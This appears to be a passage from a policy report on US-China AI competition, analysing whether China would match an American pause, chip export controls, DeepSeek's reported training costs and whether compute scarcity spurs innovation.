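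The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN. Even supporters expected little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts and advises against trading concessions. Such contact could make a later agreement easier to reach, but it cannot itself produce a joint slowdown.

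### When a pause is the best reply to a pause

Whether China would match an American pause depends on what it expects to gain by continuing, how dangerous it thinks the next models would be, and whether it believes the pause is real. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors interact.

Suppose the leader has paused and the follower has caught up. For the follower, reaching the next capabilities alone is worth 10, a loss of control is worth −100, and stopping is worth 0. If going on has a probability p of ending in a loss of control, its expected value is 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only when p is below about 9%. A follower that thinks the risk is higher than that should stop, even though it could take the lead.

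Now let there be a chance q that the leader is secretly still at work. The follower then faces the danger whether it stops or not, because the leader is creating it. If it stops, it also falls behind, at a cost of 20. Averaging over both cases, going on is better than stopping by:

(1 − q) × [10(1 − p) − 100p] + 20q

| Chance that going on ends in a loss of control (p) | Value of going on if the pause is real | Chance of a secret programme (q) above which going on is better |
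|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | Always better |
| 20% | −12 | 37.5% |
| 50% | −45 | 69% |

At 5% the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by going on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If both go on, neither wins the prize and both bear the danger, so each scores −5, compared with 0 if both stop. Promises would do little here, and a joint pause would need inspections and penalties. At 20% it is an assurance game, in which each side does best by stopping if the other has really stopped and by going on if it hasn't. Each side therefore mainly needs to be convinced that the other has stopped. A more frightened follower would stop even if it were less sure that its rival had.

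The September talks might therefore matter more than their thin results suggest, because information about incidents could raise Beijing's estimate of the danger. Helen Toner, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks the United States could do a lot to influence China by honestly showing what it is observing and how it is responding. She calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. But a president who calls the dangers exaggerated works against this. If Washington doesn't believe in the risk, Beijing has less reason to believe in it and more reason to question the purpose of a pause.

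Fear of AI doesn't always favour stopping, either. It would push China to stop if the fear were of its own models, but the Center for American Progress suspects that the party worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it controls, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. A government that thought this way would welcome an American pause, because the pause would remove the threat it feared most, but it would still put p low for Chinese models and keep developing them.

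Beijing also has some grounds for calling the pause a trick. Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead and to keep the lead "as large as possible" in the meantime. Even without a secret programme, such a pause would leave China permanently second, because the Americans would resume whenever China came close. But the same condition makes racing less attractive, because China couldn't get to lead alone by continuing. It would have to choose between a safer second place and a closer, riskier race.

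The follower does not have to decide immediately whether to pause too. It can keep working towards the level at which the leader stopped and see whether the pause holds. This protects the follower if the leader was lying, and it does not move the global frontier, because those capabilities already exist. If the United States paused, China would therefore most likely continue at first, even if it were willing to stop later. American critics would probably cite the continued work as proof that the pause had failed, even though the frontier would not yet have moved.

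Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, give a reason to expect more willingness to cooperate once the two countries are level. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should race an opponent who starts at the beginning. Two runners who both start at the beginning should agree to cancel the race if they can. When the two countries are level, either could plausibly lose, so a truce is more attractive.

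They raise an objection to their own analogy. The AI race may have momentum, meaning that each extra step ahead is worth more than the last, as it would be if capable AI sped up economic growth or its own development. A country that is already winning should then race harder. They reply that the first steps ahead are worth the least in such a race and that a rival can match early investments, so near-equals have little to gain by racing. That holds at the start, but if the Americans had paused for a year and needed months to get back to full speed, China's investments would go unmatched for a while, and its first steps ahead might lead to much more valuable ones. Momentum therefore strengthens the case for a truce at parity only if both countries can resume quickly.

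If the race has momentum, Amodei's strategy is also harder to carry out. A wide lead gives America more time to pause safely, but momentum would make the same lead increase the reward for continuing, so the country with the most room to pause would be the least inclined to.

### How large a lead is enough

Qian reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Nobody she met in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough, so she infers from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks the obstacle is psychological. The Epoch Capabilities Index has consistently shown China well behind, yet many Americans still feel the shock of DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and look for a hidden advantage that benchmarks miss.

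Opponents of slowing AI down can always find a Chinese strength to cite. Some point to what goes into AI, such as engineers, electricity and data. Others grant that America leads at the frontier but say that China is better at selling AI products, spreading open models or putting AI to use, so America must keep the one advantage it has. Qian says people who argue this way confuse ambitions with achievements, resources with useful capabilities, and single examples with the whole picture. Electricity is an example, since industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply and the country generates less per person than the United States does. If every Chinese strength counts as a reason not to slow down, she warns, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

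Bessent's interview of 20 November fits her description. He said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, that Washington was tightening its limits on them, and that American companies still had to keep their lead. He didn't suggest that the lead in chips left room to slow down.

There are also reasons besides fear to want a larger lead. A theft could wipe out most of a lead overnight, outsiders can only guess at the internal lead, and automated research could make a few months matter much more. Someone who took these risks seriously would want more than seven months. Qian shows that policymakers have not said how much more, and without a target, a lead can't serve as a condition for slowing down.

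Others argue that being behind at all is dangerous. Prasad and Welch wrote *AI Race* for ChinaTalk after thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. They distinguish definite races, which have a finish line, from indefinite ones, which never end and in which a country must always stay ahead. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Either side could always build another battleship, and Germany feared attack whenever its fleet fell behind.

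Prasad and Welch give two reasons why a Chinese lead would matter. First, if China developed economically transformative AI before the United States, its economy could pull away from America's at an increasing rate. Economic weight decided the Second World War, as the Allies replaced their losses and outproduced the Axis. Second, Chinese leaders who saw that they had caught up with the United States, but did not expect it to last, might decide to act against Taiwan while they could. Prasad and Welch borrow the term "temporal claustrophobia" for this now-or-never pressure. Japan's leaders felt it in late 1941, when they expected their dependence on the United States only to grow.

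The Taiwan argument is more relevant to a pause, because it concerns a temporary Chinese advantage, which a pause might create. Its weak point is the link between AI models and military confidence. Prasad and Welch describe Chinese leaders judging their country's economic position, and a few months of leading on a benchmark would hardly change that position, especially since China has far fewer chips to run its models. The danger would be much greater if the new models gave China a direct military capability, such as cyberattacks that American defenders could not stop.

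Prasad and Welch's definition of an indefinite race permits more slowing than they recommend. They illustrate it with two hikers and a bear, where each hiker needs only to outrun the other. By that logic, a country that is seven months ahead can lose some of that lead and still be ahead, but Prasad and Welch want America to increase its lead unless fears about AI safety become overwhelming. A halt would not open the window they fear over Taiwan if it ended before China caught up, though a longer one could unless China had stopped as well.

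## What DeepSeek shows about chip controls

To keep racing during an American pause, China would need chips. People who doubt that Washington can withhold them usually cite DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, and a month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1. The NASDAQ index fell by more than 3% on 27 January 2025, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, but DeepSeek's own papers support a narrower conclusion.

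### Four years of controls

Washington has closed gaps in the chip controls one at a time, and has sometimes loosened the controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) give the dates of the early steps, and Kumar and Sahu's *Where Are They Now* (2026) covers the H200.

| Date | Change in American rules | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China | The H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly |
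| October 2023 | Ban on the H800 | The H20, a much slower chip |
| December 2024 | Ban on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips | Stocks bought since July, when the press reported the plan |
| April to July 2025 | Halt to H20 sales, then permission to resume | The H20, though Beijing warned companies off it in August |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 under licence | Up to 75,000 H200s for each of ten approved companies |
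| November 2026 | Licences for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies abroad | Smaller rentals, and data centres inside the US |

RAND says the Commerce Department realised its mistake over the H800 within a month, then took almost another year to correct it. Chinese companies bought H800s legally in the meantime.

Since 2025 Beijing has sometimes been stricter than Washington. In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. Kumar and Sahu trace this to a January directive telling customs agents to block the chip, while officials told companies not to buy it unless they had to. The American rule issued in November requires a licence before a foreign data centre can rent a Chinese company the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s or H200s, yet Washington has been willing to license the sale of 750,000 H200s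 to ten Chinese companies. Trump defended such sales on the day the rental rule came out, saying "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### Renting the chips instead

Before November 2026 the controls applied to shipments of chips, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still pay to use one in a data centre abroad. This was already common in January 2025. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance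 and other Chinese companies. By the end of 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Independent Singapore's *China’s AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025).

The Biden administration had tried to limit China's rental of overseas compute with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced. IFP estimates, cited by Natixis in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, suggest that overseas rental already provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and could have reached 32% in 2027. South-east Asia supplies about two thirds of the rented compute.

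A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, finally prompted action. American officials suspected it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. The Commerce Department issued its rule on 16 November, four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him 11 days later. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US and meets reporting requirements. VOA reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

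Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the US, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a company could in principle avoid the rule by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how many licences Washington grants.

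### What the $5.6 million paid for

In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It breaks the work down by GPU-hour, meaning one chip running for one hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extra training to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
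| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training took about 54 days. The widely quoted total is what the final run would have cost a company renting chips at $2 an hour each. DeepSeek says in the same passage that this total excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes researchers' salaries, because it covers only chip rental.

Earlier research usually costs more than the final training run. If V3's final run took up the same share of spending as Denain and Wu estimate for final runs at Zhipu and MiniMax, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $45 million on compute for every $5.6 million it spent on final runs. That is still cheap by American standards, but it gives little support to the claim that anyone with a few million dollars can train a frontier model.

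Training R1 added little to the cost of V3 because R1 started from that model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, and for another 80 hours to train R1. The total was about 142,000 GPU-hours, or $285,000 at the price DeepSeek assumed for V3. DeepSeek had run its earlier tests on A100s.

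Those A100s were part of a much older stock. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s that the company built in 2021, a year before the first controls. It used a cheaper version of the chip and a simpler network than Nvidia's standard system, and reached about 80% of that system's speed at half the cost. The engineers had planned it for models with under a billion parameters, and later added faster links between chips so that it could train language models. RAND suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may owe a good deal to this early supply. DeepSeek used the A100s for some of the research that the $5.6 million omits, so the cost and hardware of the final run don't show everything the company needed.

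Part of V3's low cost was also predictable. RAND estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, so at that rate a model as good as GPT-4 should have needed about a sixth as much compute. R1 is harder to explain this way. It came four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and in that time better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by only 30%, not the 90% that Epoch AI's rough figures imply, though DeepSeek also had o1's example to follow.

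The November 2026 threshold would not have stopped R1. Its reinforcement learning used 512 chips, fewer than the 750 that a Chinese company can rent without the data centre needing a licence. V3's cluster was nearly three times the limit, but 750 H100s could have done the same pre-training in about five months. Frontier runs in 2026 are far larger, so the rule probably does limit them. But a follower repeating the work of two years earlier could do much of it with the compute the rule still allows.

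### Three readings of the same model

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. It also said that the black market in chips and the rental of chips abroad had weakened the controls before DeepSeek. Its main claim is conditional on DeepSeek's reported training costs being accurate. They may well be, but the company never presented them as the full cost of developing V3. Brookings discloses donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which all have an interest in AI chips and cloud computing, and says the donations did not influence the article.

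RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reply that DeepSeek got most of its chips before the controls took full effect. The foundation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) dates that full effect to October 2023 and adds that a new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver. It argues that Chinese companies could rely on stockpiles for a while and pay for the extra electricity older chips use, but that the American advantage would grow as American companies moved to newer chips and Chinese stocks aged.

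DeepSeek's A100s came before the controls, but its H800s came after the first ones, during the year when Washington still allowed their sale to China. V3 is therefore fair evidence that the October 2022 rules were badly designed, but much weaker evidence about the October 2023 rules, under which DeepSeek could not have bought the same chips. RAND says the H20, the best Nvidia chip then available to DeepSeek, has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. If that ratio carried over to training, pre-training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. In that case, DeepSeek could still have finished in 54 days with nearly 14,000 H20s, at a much higher cost.

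DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree with RAND about what limits his company. He told an interviewer that money had never been its problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He had some reason to complain, since he would benefit if Washington lifted the ban. But admitting to a shortage weakens the argument that the controls don't work, and the company's later troubles fit what he said. In August 2025 it delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Government officials had encouraged it to use those chips, so politics may have contributed to the delay as well as the shortage.

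Liang's remark shows that the controls constrained DeepSeek, but not how long they delayed it, since a company can sincerely complain about a ban that sets it back only three weeks.

### Where China would be without controls

Kumar and Sahu observe that America's lead over China in chips has widened under the controls while its lead in models has narrowed. They cite a Stanford report that the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026, down from over 30 percentage points in May 2023. On Epoch's index the lag has been steadier, averaging seven months. These figures track the change since 2023, but judging the controls would require comparing China in 2026 with where it would have been had Nvidia been free to sell it anything.

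Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without chip controls. A narrowing gap is consistent with the controls having delayed them by a year, if they would otherwise have taken the lead, but also with the controls not having delayed them at all.

The Foundation for American Innovation also says that without controls, tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips would suddenly start flowing into China, which would soon overtake the US. That quantity is hard to believe because it is far more than IFP's estimate of American output for all of 2026, and American companies would still have bought most of that output.

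Comparing budgets gives a more cautious estimate of the controls' effect. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend, on average, about nine times as much a year as Alibaba. If Chinese companies could have bought the same chips at the same prices, the top American companies might have had about nine times their compute, instead of the 16 times that IFP finds. By IFP's conversion, the American lead would then be about ten months instead of 13, so the controls would account for just under three of the 13 months.

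This comparison is crude, and the true figure could be higher or lower:

- Alibaba set its budget while it could not legally buy the best chips, and might have spent more if it could. Beijing also announced a $139 billion plan for AI data centres in January 2025. If Chinese spending had matched American spending, the controls would account for the whole 13 months.
- Beijing has turned down the H20 and H200 to protect its own chip industry. It might have restricted American chips to some extent even without the controls, in which case lifting them would have brought China less compute than its budgets suggest.
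- Cloud companies spend much of their money on serving customers, so the ratio between budgets is not the ratio between the sums that developers spend on research.

A three-month delay is less than the controls' defenders tend to imply, but it is a large part of an American lead that has averaged seven months. The delay would grow if American compute kept increasing faster than Chinese compute. If the American compute advantage doubled every year, China would lose a further three and a quarter months annually and advance at about three quarters of the American pace. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted this kind of gradual loss for 2025 to 2027.

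### The record to December 2026

By late 2026 the prediction had not clearly come true. DeepSeek previewed V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. It runs on chips from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon, but Kumar and Sahu cite several sources who say that DeepSeek trained it on both H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Other accounts differ. If Kumar and Sahu's sources are right, chips that Washington barred from sale to China in October 2023 were still helping to train DeepSeek's best model in 2026. This fits the argument that controls take years to work, though it also suggests that stockpiles last longer than supporters of the controls hoped.

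Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that persuaded some Americans in July that China had caught up, benefited from a different gap in the chip controls. Moonshot trains on rented compute and prefers overseas providers, a person who knows its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times). Moonshot credits K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture. Both could have contributed, since a good architecture still needs chips to train it.

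Defenders of the controls therefore have an explanation for each Chinese success. DeepSeek had H800s, Moonshot rented chips, and both had access to American models' answers. Each explanation is plausible, but together they can make the case for controls impossible to refute, because every year since 2022 there has been some open gap to blame. Anyone planning an American slowdown would have to rely on the controls as they are, gaps included. It is more useful to ask how far closing a given gap sets back the companies that depended on it, and the effects of the November rule have begun to show this.

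Zhipu, the first company reported to have been hurt by the rule, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. The rule took effect on 19 November and Zhipu was already late by the 26th, too soon for a new restriction on data centres to have caused much of the delay. One of Reuters' sources said that better defences against distillation were partly to blame. The rule is still a reason to expect further delay, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with a quarter of the parameters planned for GLM-5.5. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

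Moonshot is more exposed. Reuters' source, one insider, guesses that its next flagship, Kimi K4, will arrive around the middle of 2027 in the worst case, if the company loses all its overseas compute. Moonshot has scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information, and is looking for compute in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers.

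The next year should test the controls better than DeepSeek did, because they now affect some Chinese companies more than others. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others mix Nvidia and Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that defences against distillation mainly affect post-training and the smaller releases between flagships, whereas losing rented compute affects the pre-training runs that flagships need. If the rental rule works, Moonshot's and Alibaba's flagships should be delayed in 2027 while their smaller releases continue, and developers already used to Huawei's chips should be less affected. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, and China to become less vulnerable to such restrictions later.

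The gap estimates from late 2026 came too early to show any of this, because they measured models that developers had mostly trained before the rule existed.

### Where the chips go instead

If the controls set China back three months, that does not delay the global frontier while American companies keep working at full speed. It might even bring the frontier forward, because buyers want more chips than factories can make in a year, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China goes to someone else, most likely an American company.

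The Foundation for American Innovation relies on this when it warns that without controls chip prices would "equalize", rising for American companies and falling for Chinese ones. It offers this as a reason to keep the controls, and it is a good reason if the goal is for America to lead. But cheaper chips for the leader count against the controls if the goal is more time before the most capable systems arrive.

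The effect is probably small. As an invented example, suppose the controls move a tenth of the world's AI chips from China to the US, so that the US has 75% instead of 65% and China 15% instead of 25%. The US then has 15% more compute than it would have had, which by IFP's conversion speeds it up by about three weeks. China has 40% less, because the same number of chips is a larger share of its total, and this slows it by nearly two and a half months. The US lead grows by about three months, mostly because China slows down, but the frontier still arrives about three weeks early.

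In November 2026, data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers, according to Ronit Jain, who runs a company that tracks the rental market. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in under a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. Operators have a reason to find new customers quickly, as Natixis' research cites an estimate that a cluster bought mostly with debt has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its costs.

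The price is weak evidence on its own. It was already falling in October, before the rule, and Jain is building an exchange for trading compute, so he has an interest in talking about the market. The chips also may not go to a frontier developer, since the new renter might use them to run a customer service chatbot. Rented compute was 23% of China's total in 2026, and China had about 15% of the world's chips in 2024, so the rented chips are between 3% and 4% of the world's supply. Even if every chip that Chinese companies rented abroad went to American developers, American compute would increase by only about 5%, equivalent to about a week of progress. China would lose a little over a month on average, and Moonshot would lose much more.

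Over a longer period, the controls could also reduce the total number of chips, if Chinese orders would have led Nvidia's suppliers to build more factories. American companies might then have fewer chips than without the controls. At present, demand seems strong enough to justify new factories without China. Even after its fall, the B300's rental price was more than 50% higher than a year earlier.

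The controls bring the frontier forward by perhaps a few weeks if American companies keep working, but they would delay it if those companies stopped. If China would need a year to catch up and the controls account for three months of that, it would need only nine months without them. In a two-year American halt, the controls would therefore increase the delay from nine months to 12, assuming China worked at full pace after catching up.

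## Whether scarcity speeds up innovation for everyone

Moving chips from Chinese buyers to American ones might bring the frontier forward by a few weeks. Some critics of the controls go further and claim that a shortage of chips forces Chinese engineers to invent methods that need less compute. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in *The Open Weight Advantage*, suggests that the controls may be limiting compute while "backfiring on the metric that actually matters, frontier performance", by which he means the performance of Chinese models. But an American model has been at the frontier of Epoch AI's index continuously since 2023, so Chinese methods can bring the global frontier forward only if American developers use them too. If they did, a brake on China would speed up AI progress for everyone.

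Scarcity speeds up innovation for everyone only if it causes an invention that developers with more compute were not about to find themselves and that they then adopt. The efficiency gain also has to be large compared with the gains the industry makes every year.

### What the economics requires

John Hicks gave the classic version of this idea in 1932, arguing that when one input becomes relatively expensive, the change is "itself a spur to invention" aimed at using less of it. Economic historians have used the same reasoning to explain why 19th-century America, which was short of workers, mechanised faster than Britain.

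*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) showed that the effect of labor scarcity on innovation depends on the kind of technology. A shortage of workers encourages technology that makes an extra worker less valuable, such as machines that take over workers' tasks. It discourages technology that makes each worker more productive, because there are fewer workers to use it. Most standard models of economic growth assume the second kind, so they predict that scarcity slows innovation.

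An efficient training method seems closer to a tool that makes workers more productive. If it halves the compute needed to train a model, every chip does the work of two. Anthropic likewise calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months at any scale, as in IFP's conversion, halving the requirement gains a developer with 1,000 chips as much time as one with 16,000. But the developer with 1,000 chips will find it harder to run the experiments that lead to the method. Scarcity could still move a company's engineers from building bigger models to saving compute, without increasing total progress.

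Acemoglu also shows that when firms in a competitive market choose their own technology, scarcity cannot lead them to make a small change that raises net output, because they would already have made it. A net gain is possible only if something else had kept firms from making the change, such as most of the benefit going to other firms. This could be true of AI, since a company that publishes a new method helps its rivals and so has too little reason to look for one.

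The best historical evidence is Hanlon's (2014) study of British cotton mills during the American Civil War, *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*. A naval blockade cut off the Southern states, which had supplied 77% of the mills' cotton, so the mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to spin. Patents for the three kinds of machine that cleaned and prepared cotton rose sharply, peaking three years into the war. Hanlon estimates that waste from Indian cotton fell by 19–30% between 1862 and 1868. Scarcity redirected invention, but the industry's output had fallen by as much as half, and the new machines mainly solved problems with Indian cotton. Some of DeepSeek's work may be similar. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the company's engineers developed ways to make up for the slow connections between H800s, and a developer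 with H100s needs these methods less.

Environmental economists have a similar debate about pollution rules. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed standards can trigger innovations that offset the cost of complying. In *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, Lanoie and Ambec distinguish a weak version of this hypothesis, in which rules stimulate some innovation, from a strong version, in which the savings from innovation exceed the cost of complying. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013) still found conflicting evidence in *The porter hypothesis at 20*.

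*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That supports the weak version but doesn't show that the companies ended up better off. Unlike the strong version, the claim about the frontier could hold even if China lost overall, because American developers could still gain from its inventions, but only if those inventions are useful to companies that have plenty of chips.

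### Where the methods came from

Mixture-of-experts, one of the methods people usually credit to scarcity, saves compute by passing each token through only a few of the model's many sections, called experts. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

Most of the others reduce the memory or computation needed for attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens in a text to interpret the current one. The model stores data about every earlier token in fast memory, and multi-head latent attention compresses that data. Ordinary attention also compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token only with selected earlier ones. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary, so a text twice as long takes about twice the computation.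 Moonshot combines linear and ordinary attention to handle texts of up to a million tokens, according to Chan (2026).

Low-precision training stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one and half as long to send from chip to chip, which helps on chips with slow connections, such as the H800. Using too few digits makes the model worse.

All of these ideas have earlier versions from outside China:

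| Method | Earlier version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Academic work from 1991; Google's language models from 2017 | DeepSeek, January 2024 |
| Latent attention | Google's grouped-query attention, which shares notes between parts of the model, May 2023 | DeepSeek, May 2024 |
| Sparse attention | OpenAI, 2019 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
| Linear attention | A largely Swiss group, 2020 | Moonshot, 2025 |
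| 8-bit training | A British company, June 2022 | DeepSeek's V3, December 2024 |

The Chinese versions are more than copies. Latent attention, for instance, saves memory in a different way from Google's method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3 and Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. V3 used 17 of them, nine of which date from before the first controls in October 2022. Of the eight later ones, five came from DeepSeek and three from the US, France and Singapore. One of DeepSeek's five was a variant of a method others had already published, and another was a test of such a method. Barnett thinks his list overstates the Chinese share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

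His list leaves out whatever closed companies keep secret. It also covers only pre-training, so it omits group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek also invented and that uses less compute. The method scores a model's attempts at a problem against each other, so the developer doesn't have to train a second model to predict the scores.

### Whether scarcity produced them

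All five of DeepSeek's own methods date from 2024, after the controls took effect, so scarcity could have caused them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says only that limited compute "likely incentivized" such advances.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's output of research papers on saving compute rose relative to America's after the October 2022 export controls. But it compares the number of these papers, not their share of each country's AI research. If China went from 100 such papers a quarter to 200 and the US from 100 to 150, the measure would rise by 50 even if Chinese researchers were no more interested in efficiency than before. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, and ChatGPT appeared only weeks after the controls and drew researchers everywhere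 to language models.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers copied more language-model code from the website GitHub around the dates of American policy changes. The average project gained 0.143 extra copies a week from China and 0.012 from the US. But they inferred developers' countries from the time of day, and the hours they counted as Chinese include most of Europe's working day. Copying code is also a sign of demand for open software rather than of invention.

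Barnett's estimates of how much compute each method took to develop are evidence against the idea that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovations. Three of the five methods that took the most compute were DeepSeek's, including latent attention and its version of mixture of experts. Methods have needed more compute every year, so recent ones tend to rank high. Even so, DeepSeek found these methods by running large experiments, which it could do partly because it had bought 10,000 A100s before the export controls.

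The controls also caused only part of the shortage. The American advantage in compute is about four doublings, and the comparison of budgets suggests the controls account for less than one of them. If shortages make engineers inventive, Chinese engineers would have had most of that motivation without the controls. DeepSeek may be an exception, since its founder said money had never been its problem.

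### Whether American developers needed them, and used them

Epoch AI suggests that a developer with fewer chips has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a leader may keep to proven training methods because a failed run would cost it many times more. Leaders might therefore find some innovations later than DeepSeek did.

Epoch AI still doubts that developers with little compute innovate faster overall. Researchers need compute to check whether a method still works in larger models. Some of the best methods save more compute as training runs get larger, so they help the leaders most. The transformer, the design behind almost all language models, is one example. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Google and OpenAI had plenty of compute when they developed transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and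 the first reasoning models.

Leading AI companies also want to save compute. Anthropic has more demand for Claude than it can serve, so running the model with less compute would immediately bring in revenue. Google published its solution to attention's memory problem a year before DeepSeek published its own. Chan reports that American companies and chipmakers are working together on 4-bit formats, although he thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research.

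American developers use Chinese methods. Llama 3, for example, uses rotary position embedding to encode each token's position in a text. A Chinese company published that method in February 2021, 20 months before the controls, and it is the only Chinese method among the 24 that Barnett lists for Llama 3. Meta released Llama 3 too early to have made much use of DeepSeek's 2024 work, so we can't tell from it whether American companies adopted methods that Chinese developers invented under the controls.

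Little public evidence exists for later models because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their designs. Epoch AI, like ChinaTalk, expects ideas to travel in both directions, particularly when Chinese models are open. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers mention Chinese open models in papers about as often as Chinese researchers do, while American patents hardly mention them. They suspect that lawyers keep the names out of patents. Neither count shows how frontier models are designed.

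### If American companies were short of compute

A cap on American compute would create scarcity at the frontier itself, so any innovation it prompted would not have to spread there from China. Barnett tested how much research could continue under such a cap. About half the methods on his list needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone would be unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically, and that export controls would be unlikely to slow it in China.

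His figures include only the experiments in the published papers, so they leave out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. But a researcher under a cap would probably use compute more carefully. The compute needed to develop a method is also rising. If the trend continues to 2028, the median method will need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level would prevent about half of new methods.

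Continued gains in efficiency would weaken a cap on compute, but they would bring the frontier forward only if they more than made up for the lost compute. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If American companies lost three quarters of their compute, then to keep their original pace they would need a fourfold gain in efficiency beyond what they would make anyway, equal to about 15 months of normal progress. Nothing in the record of DeepSeek or of cotton suggests that scarcity adds that much.

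### A Chinese chip industry

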